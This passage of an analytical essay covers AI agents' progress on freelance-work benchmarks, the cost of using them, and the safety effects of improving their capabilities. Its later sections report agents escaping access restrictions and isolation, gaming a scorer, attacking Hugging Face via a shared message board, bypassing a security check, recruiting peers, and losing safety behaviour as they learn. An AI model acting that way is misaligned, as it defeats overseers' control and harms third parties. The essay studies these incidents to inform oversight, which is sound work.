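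The loop also prompts an agent to keep working. The first agents tested on the index used less than a tenth of their budgets, and a larger budget doesn't help an agent that treats its work as finished. The Center reports that the critic helped agents use extra money to produce better work, but gives no separate figure for the critic's effect.

The critic probably approved work far too easily. The Center set its budgets so that few projects would reach the limit, which suggests that most loops ended with the critic's approval. Human reviewers then rejected 92% of Opus 4.8's projects and 84% of Fable 5's. The loop therefore tested a lenient critic, and a strict one might help much more if the first agent could fix the faults the critic found.

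Measuring the critic's effect would be fairly cheap. Rerunning Opus 4.8 without the critic on all 240 projects would cost at most $12,000 in computing. Judging the results would take about 137 hours of reviewers' time, at 11.4 minutes per review and three reviewers per project.

### Screen control, scaffolds and computing

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in a scaffold where it worked by typing commands and 0.8% in one where it could also see the screen and use a mouse. They conclude that the models of 2025 couldn't yet take full advantage of screen control.

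The evidence for that is thin, because the difference is four projects against two and only the command-line version came with ready-made generators for images, speech and video. The comparison does suggest that giving an agent a mouse doesn't give it the skill to use design software well. Nobody has supplied that skill from outside, for example by having a person operate the software on the agent's instructions.

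Switching between well-developed scaffolds seems to matter little. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports pass rates of 24.0%, 23.0% and 21.1% for GPT-5.5 in three of them, and the scaffold with 23.0% ranks first by average score. A scaffold can matter much more when it lacks something the task needs, such as the question-asking tool that helped GPT-5.5 so much on incomplete briefs.

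More time and computing remain untested by themselves, because the freelance test raised its limits while the models were also changing.

A new model can change the results more than any of these adjustments. In a Remote Labor Index ranking dated 10 November, cited in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, a difference of about 56 projects. But a new model may be better at drawing, checking, planning and using software, so we can't tell from the jump which improvement mattered.

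### Feedback from human experts

In UpBench, freelancers graded an agent's work and explained what was wrong, and the agent then tried again. Yi and colleagues report the share of jobs each agent had completed before and after this feedback.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
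| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork advertises this as an increase of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's gain of 14 points divided by its low starting score.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second chance. Results from *APEX-Agents*, the test of office work, give a rough idea of how much. GPT-5.2 passed 11% of those tasks every time and another 29% only sometimes. Its overall rate of 23% implies that it passed those 29% on about 41% of attempts. Retrying each failure once would then add about

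0.29 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 7 percentage points

If the same were true of simple freelance jobs, a second try could account for half or more of the gain. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a guide to how large the problem could be.

The feedback also supplied more than one ability. An expert who writes that a spreadsheet lacks a column has checked the work for the agent, and if she explains how to fill the column, she has also supplied knowledge of the trade. About four fifths of the retried jobs still failed, so telling an agent what is wrong often isn't enough for it to fix the work.

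Feedback helped some kinds of work more than others. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, but that is only four more of the 14 jobs. Across the 91 engineering and architecture jobs, its rate rose only from 56% to 60%, while GPT-5's rose from 30% to 51%. In administrative work, Claude went from 21% to 27%. An expert's comments couldn't help an agent read a client's image if its scaffold couldn't open images.

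More rounds of feedback might soon stop helping. Yi and colleagues gave Claude a second round and fitted a curve to its three results. The curve levelled off at 57% of jobs, but they warn that small errors could change this estimate a lot because the curve has three adjustable numbers and only three points.

These jobs are also easier than most freelance work. Upwork chose simple, fixed-price jobs, 90% of them priced between $10 and $200. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work sold on the site, according to *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025).

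### Comparing the gains

The next table sets these results beside the clearest trials of learning, memory and communication, by Fu, Asawa and Gulati and their colleagues.

| Capability | How researchers supplied it | Gain | Kind of work | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Hints written by people | Average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 | Simulated office internship | Hints may have given away part of the answer |
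| Long-term memory | Full history kept in the context window | 25% of the possible improvement, for the best model | Six kinds of expert work | Few, but the gain mixes recall with learning |
| Long-horizon reliability | No trial | | | |
| Judgment and taste | No trial | | | |
| Communication | Missing detail about the output supplied early | Success rose from 40% to 78% | Tasks using software tools | Few, but researchers had removed the detail on purpose |
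| Self-checking | Experts listed the faults | 11 to 14 points more jobs completed | Simple freelance jobs | Second chance; experts also gave advice |
| Computer use | Screen control added to typed commands | Success fell from 1.7% to 0.8% | Freelance projects, mostly media | Different tools; a gap of two projects |

The largest number doesn't identify the best fix. Gulati and colleagues measured the value of a missing detail on tasks where a detail was always missing. If only one brief in five lacked such a detail, supplying it would raise success across all briefs by

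0.2 × 38 = 7.6 percentage points

If one in twenty briefs lacked an important detail, the 38-point gain would shrink to about two points across all jobs. Expert feedback added 11 to 14 points across all the jobs in UpBench, so it might do more for those jobs despite the smaller figure. Nobody has measured how often real briefs have such gaps, and the true rate could reverse this ranking.

The two empty rows matter because the faults recorded on the Remote Labor Index suggested that improving quality and finishing the work would bring large gains. An experiment on taste could have a designer choose among an agent's drafts without editing the files, then compare the result with the agent's own choice. An experiment on reliability could have a person correct the agent's mistakes halfway through a project without doing any new work.

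### From better results to replacing people

A client won't use an agent just because it sometimes succeeds. Suppose the client tries the agent first and hires a person if the agent fails. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success, *H* the person's price, *c* the agent's cost and *r* the cost of reviewing its work. The expected cost is then

c + r + (1 − p)H

Hiring the person from the start costs *H*, so trying the agent first pays only if

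p × H > c + r

This assumes that the review catches every failure, that a failed attempt is worthless and that the delay costs nothing. The table uses each model's spending cap and the average price of the freelance projects, which Scale Labs puts at $633. Fable 5.2's cap isn't public, so the last row assumes it matches Fable 5's.

| Model | Success rate | Spending cap | Expected saving on the person's fee | Net result of trying every project | Net result of trying only projects that will succeed |
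|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $53 | $3 gained | $49 gained |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $50 lost | $76 gained |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $261 | $111 gained | $199 gained |

All these figures are averages per project across the whole pool, before the cost of review. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8, but at these caps a client who tried it on every project would lose money. With Opus 4.8, the client would roughly break even, gaining about $3 per project. An 11.4-minute review would cancel that gain, because it costs $4 at the projects' rate of about $22 per hour of the freelancer's time.

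Actual costs may be much lower than the caps, which are only upper limits, but the Center hasn't published what the newer agents spent. Savings may be lower too, because agents may succeed mostly on cheaper projects, as Manus did. If Manus's successes had been projects of average price, they would have saved about $16 for each project in the pool, but they were worth only about $7. If Fable 5 followed the same pattern, its expected saving would be closer to $45 than $100.

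An agent that could tell in advance which projects it would fail would be much more useful, even if it did no project any better. With Fable 5, knowing this turns a loss of $50 per project into a gain of $76. To gain that much while trying every project, the agent would have to succeed 36% of the time instead of 16%.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, because Fable 5 breaks even, before counting the cost of review, on any group of projects where it succeeds at least 24% of the time. The type of work offers some guidance, since Claude did far better on UpBench's software jobs than on its administrative ones. The index's measure of cost savings leaves this problem out. When an agent fails, the measure records no saving but doesn't subtract the cost of the failed attempt, as if the client had known not to use the agent.

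Yi and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide when human help is worth paying for. A method that succeeds more often but costs more is worthwhile when

value of the job > extra cost ÷ extra chance of success

VentureBeat reports that each round of expert review took about 20 minutes, or roughly $7 at $22 an hour. Each round fixed 18% to 23% of the jobs retried, so review would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $31 to $41, ignoring computing costs. For very cheap jobs, the client would do better to accept the agent's failures, and for very valuable ones, Yi and colleagues expect a person working alone to be the best choice.

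AI seems to have replaced freelancers on Upwork first in small contracts. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Agents probably succeed more often on small jobs, and a client who only wants a product description can write it with a chatbot and judge it in a minute. If agents succeeded equally often at every price, the cost condition would favour expensive jobs, because clients would save more on them.

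### One-off projects and lasting jobs

Most of this evidence comes from one-off projects, where an agent has little chance to benefit from experience. Mazeika and colleagues excluded kinds of work that consisted mostly of open-ended contractor roles, and UpBench includes only jobs with a single milestone. One client in UpBench wanted a full-time medical blogger and asked for a single post to see if the writer was a good match. UpBench scores the post, but the client also wanted to know how the writer would do over the following months.

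The longer a job lasts, the more review time a worker saves by learning. Suppose Ruth makes one slide deck a week for 50 weeks. Her manager spends 60 minutes reviewing the first, 40 on the second, 20 on the third and 5 on each one after that, or about six hours in total. An agent that never learned from his comments would need an hour of correction on every deck, as Ruth did on her first, and would take up 50 hours of his time.

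The value of better communication also depends on the type of job. A freelancer has to find out what each new client means, so an agent that asks badly will keep losing projects. In a lasting job, an employee has to ask what "renewal" means only once, but an agent that forgets the answer has to ask again before every deck, which is a problem with its memory rather than its communication. Better self-checking would help in both kinds of work, but it can't replace learning in a lasting job because an agent can't check for a preference it doesn't remember.

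The fix that unlocks the most freelance work may therefore do less for permanent jobs. Fable 5.2's results hint at this. It completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as any other model but did poorly in the year-long vending-machine simulation, perhaps partly because it suspected a test. No one has yet placed the same agent in a real job for several months, once with a missing ability supplied and once without.

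## How the order of fixes affects safety

An agent's weaknesses limit the harm it can do as well as the work it can take over. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that fully autonomous cyberattacks were still rare because AI couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Developers must fix the same weakness before an agent can finish a week's work alone. The order of fixes matters because an agent may gain one ability long before another that would have kept it in check.

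The evidence on how the order of fixes affects safety is uneven. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show what long-running agents did when they met an obstacle, and experiments show that agents can become less safe as they learn. Most claims about judgment, and about copies that share what they learn, are based on argument rather than incidents or experiments.

### Continual learning and the tested model

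AI companies run most of their safety tests before they release a model. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests would protect people less if a model could later learn unsafe behaviour or forget its safety training.

Their argument is mainly about changes to a model's parameters, but researchers have also tested how learning from notes affects safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up notes from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes, then gave them harmful requests. With a fixed set of notes, all seven models did worse on all three safety tests. In a second version of the experiment, agents kept adding notes as they worked. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of these agents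 carried out in a web browser.

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column shows that a longer prompt wasn't the cause. Zhao and colleagues think the notes made the agents less safe because they recorded how to complete tasks but never when to stop. No model returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. Adding notes about past refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

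*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a programming agent. After the agent had learned from three rounds of ordinary coding problems, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases, it neither refused nor did what the request asked. If it failed some of those because it lacked the skill, a more capable agent with the same notes would do more harm.

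Shao and colleagues also gave agents invented work histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models took the shortcut again even though it harmed the customer or the business. For example, a customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the histories to tempt the agents, so agents may take such shortcuts less often in real work. Still, an agent in Ruth's job could similarly learn that her manager approves decks faster when they leave out awkward figures.

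*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system isn't a safe alternative, because it gets worse as the world changes. A system that learns could also adopt new safety rules without retraining from scratch. Some agents failed because they relied on outdated tool calls, which supports the first point, although they failed because of what they had learned. Learning helps safety only if the agent learns the right thing, which the experiments suggest won't happen by default.

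One safeguard is to treat every change to an agent's notes, instructions or tools as a new version of the product. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends rerunning tests built from past failures, releasing the new version to a small share of users first, and restoring the old version if the new one misbehaves. This slows improvement, and an agent that learns from every task would need testing almost constantly. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) proposes safeguards that also learn, quickly turning recent feedback into written safety rules and more slowly updating a separate guard model. The guard model would then also differ from the version the company tested.

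### Lessons shared across copies

In his June 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that copies of a model, unlike people, could merge what they learn. If copies worked in every occupation, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence" (an AI far more capable than any person) fairly quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

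Greenblatt called this reasonable, but objected that it might not happen quickly if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from each example, with the same amount of computing, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research before then, so the great change would begin before continual learning was solved. Patel himself expects a broken early version of continual learning first, which would give people some warning.

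Two practical problems could also slow how quickly agents improve by merging what they learn. Agents often draw the wrong lesson from experience, and merging wrong lessons doesn't correct them. Clients may also not allow the merging, since Ruth's firm wouldn't want a rival's agent to know what her agent had learned about the firm's customers.

Nobody has tested Patel's claim, but even if AI copies shared their lessons on a much smaller scale, it would affect safety. Goemans and colleagues warn that when a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere that model is used. A human shop assistant's habit of giving too many refunds usually stays in one shop, but if copies shared their lessons, the habit could reach every shop overnight. The correction could spread just as fast, so the risk depends on whether someone notices the habit before it does much damage.

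### Reliability without supervision

A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but people also check its work less often. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake every 100 hours, and a person checks its work every four hours. Each mistake then goes unnoticed for two hours on average, which adds up to 20 hours of uncorrected error in 1,000 hours of work. If the agent becomes twice as reliable and the person now checks every 40 hours, there are half as many mistakes, but each goes unnoticed for 20 hours on average, so the total rises to 100 hours.

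Unreliable agents also tend to give up when something blocks them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

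OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because a series of actions could be unacceptable even when each one looked fine on its own. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows an entire run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the remaining ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach in the following weeks. This is the company's own account of a small internal deployment, but it is direct evidence that a persistent agent can do harm by completing a task that it could have failed harmlessly.

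The incidents also made an earlier reassurance out of date. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents couldn't yet work alone long enough for a serious loss of human control. By July, OpenAI was running agents for days at a time.

### Memory of aims and of instructions

Some of those agents took part in a much larger incident between 8 and 13 July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had set up an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

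Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the test's scoring system. The message board let this aim outlast any one agent. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. The models did not need long-term memory of their own to do any of this.

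Deleting the shared notes had helped only briefly: OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents launched the next day had built new ones by 8 July. OpenAI has said agents were using such boards in training as early as May, so the models may have learned the habit there. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the training. If that explanation is right, wiping an agent's memory would remove its plans but not its tendency to make new ones.

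Memory can also keep an agent within its limits. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the long-running model to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer. The company gives no figures, and its finding covers only memory within a single run. By the same logic, an agent that remembered between sessions never to email clients directly wouldn't need to be told again each time.

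### Judgment about limits

An agent with better judgment would recognise more often that a task is off limits, but it might still carry on. Over 90% of the agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to the report's LessWrong edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

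Better judgment about the scorer might have prevented the attack without making the agents more honest. They already had a way to produce answers that would pass, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. If they had known it wouldn't, they could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

Better judgment in an agent would also benefit people who want to misuse it, because it could help them pick plans worth trying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it works as an agent than when it works as a chatbot. Improving agents' judgment before they get better at refusing such requests could therefore increase the harm they do. This is an inference, as no study has improved an agent's judgment alone and then measured misuse.

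### Communication with people and with other agents

Clearer reports would make agents easier to supervise, as the investigators' experience shows. They had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and they often didn't highlight the most important findings. They also made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

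A clear report helps only if someone reads it in time. In another of OpenAI's July examples, the long-running model got past a security check and said so in its comments to the user.

Agents that communicate well can also help one another do harm. Those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and reached goals that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running agent could have reached alone. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, along with the ability to infer what people believe and want, which ordinary office work also requires.

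The investigators could reconstruct much of this because the agents wrote their messages and reasoning in words. Greenblatt warned in his reply to Patel that continual learning might instead come through "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, and that this would greatly increase the risk of models pursuing the wrong aims.

### Whether developers can choose the order

Harm from agents can depend on several abilities at once, much as a product's value in Kremer's model depends on every task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a loss of control would require several capabilities working together over a long period, so holding back one could reduce the danger. The incidents suggest that agents should get better at reporting problems, remembering instructions and respecting limits before they are made more persistent or allowed to work together freely. The experiments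 suggest that continual learning should wait until companies can retest an agent as fast as it changes. Some researchers would go further and build AI that predicts without acting, then use it to help oversee agents.

The main objection is that these abilities come from the same training. An agent that keeps looking for a solution when a file is missing may also keep looking for a way around a restriction. Amodei hopes that broad training will produce skills nobody trained for, but it could also produce unwanted ones. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another.

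In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. A reader of her post suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. If so, developers would find it very hard to make agents more persistent while holding the other abilities back, because a persistent agent would look for ways to get them.

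The objection is too strong if it means that abilities always improve together. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 overall while its score for storing memories stayed at zero, and OpenAI trained its model specifically to remember instructions. But these examples don't show that a company can make an agent more persistent at work without also making it more persistent against restrictions. METR has called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If it can, developers might be able to change those runs and keep most of the useful skills.

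If developers can't separate the abilities in training, firms can still restrict them in use. They can turn off an agent's notes, limit how long it works alone, and keep it away from other agents and important systems. These limits work only if the agent can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents got around its attempt to isolate them. The limits also reduce an agent's commercial value, because an agent restricted to short sessions without memory can't do the long-running jobs that better memory and reliability were supposed to make possible.
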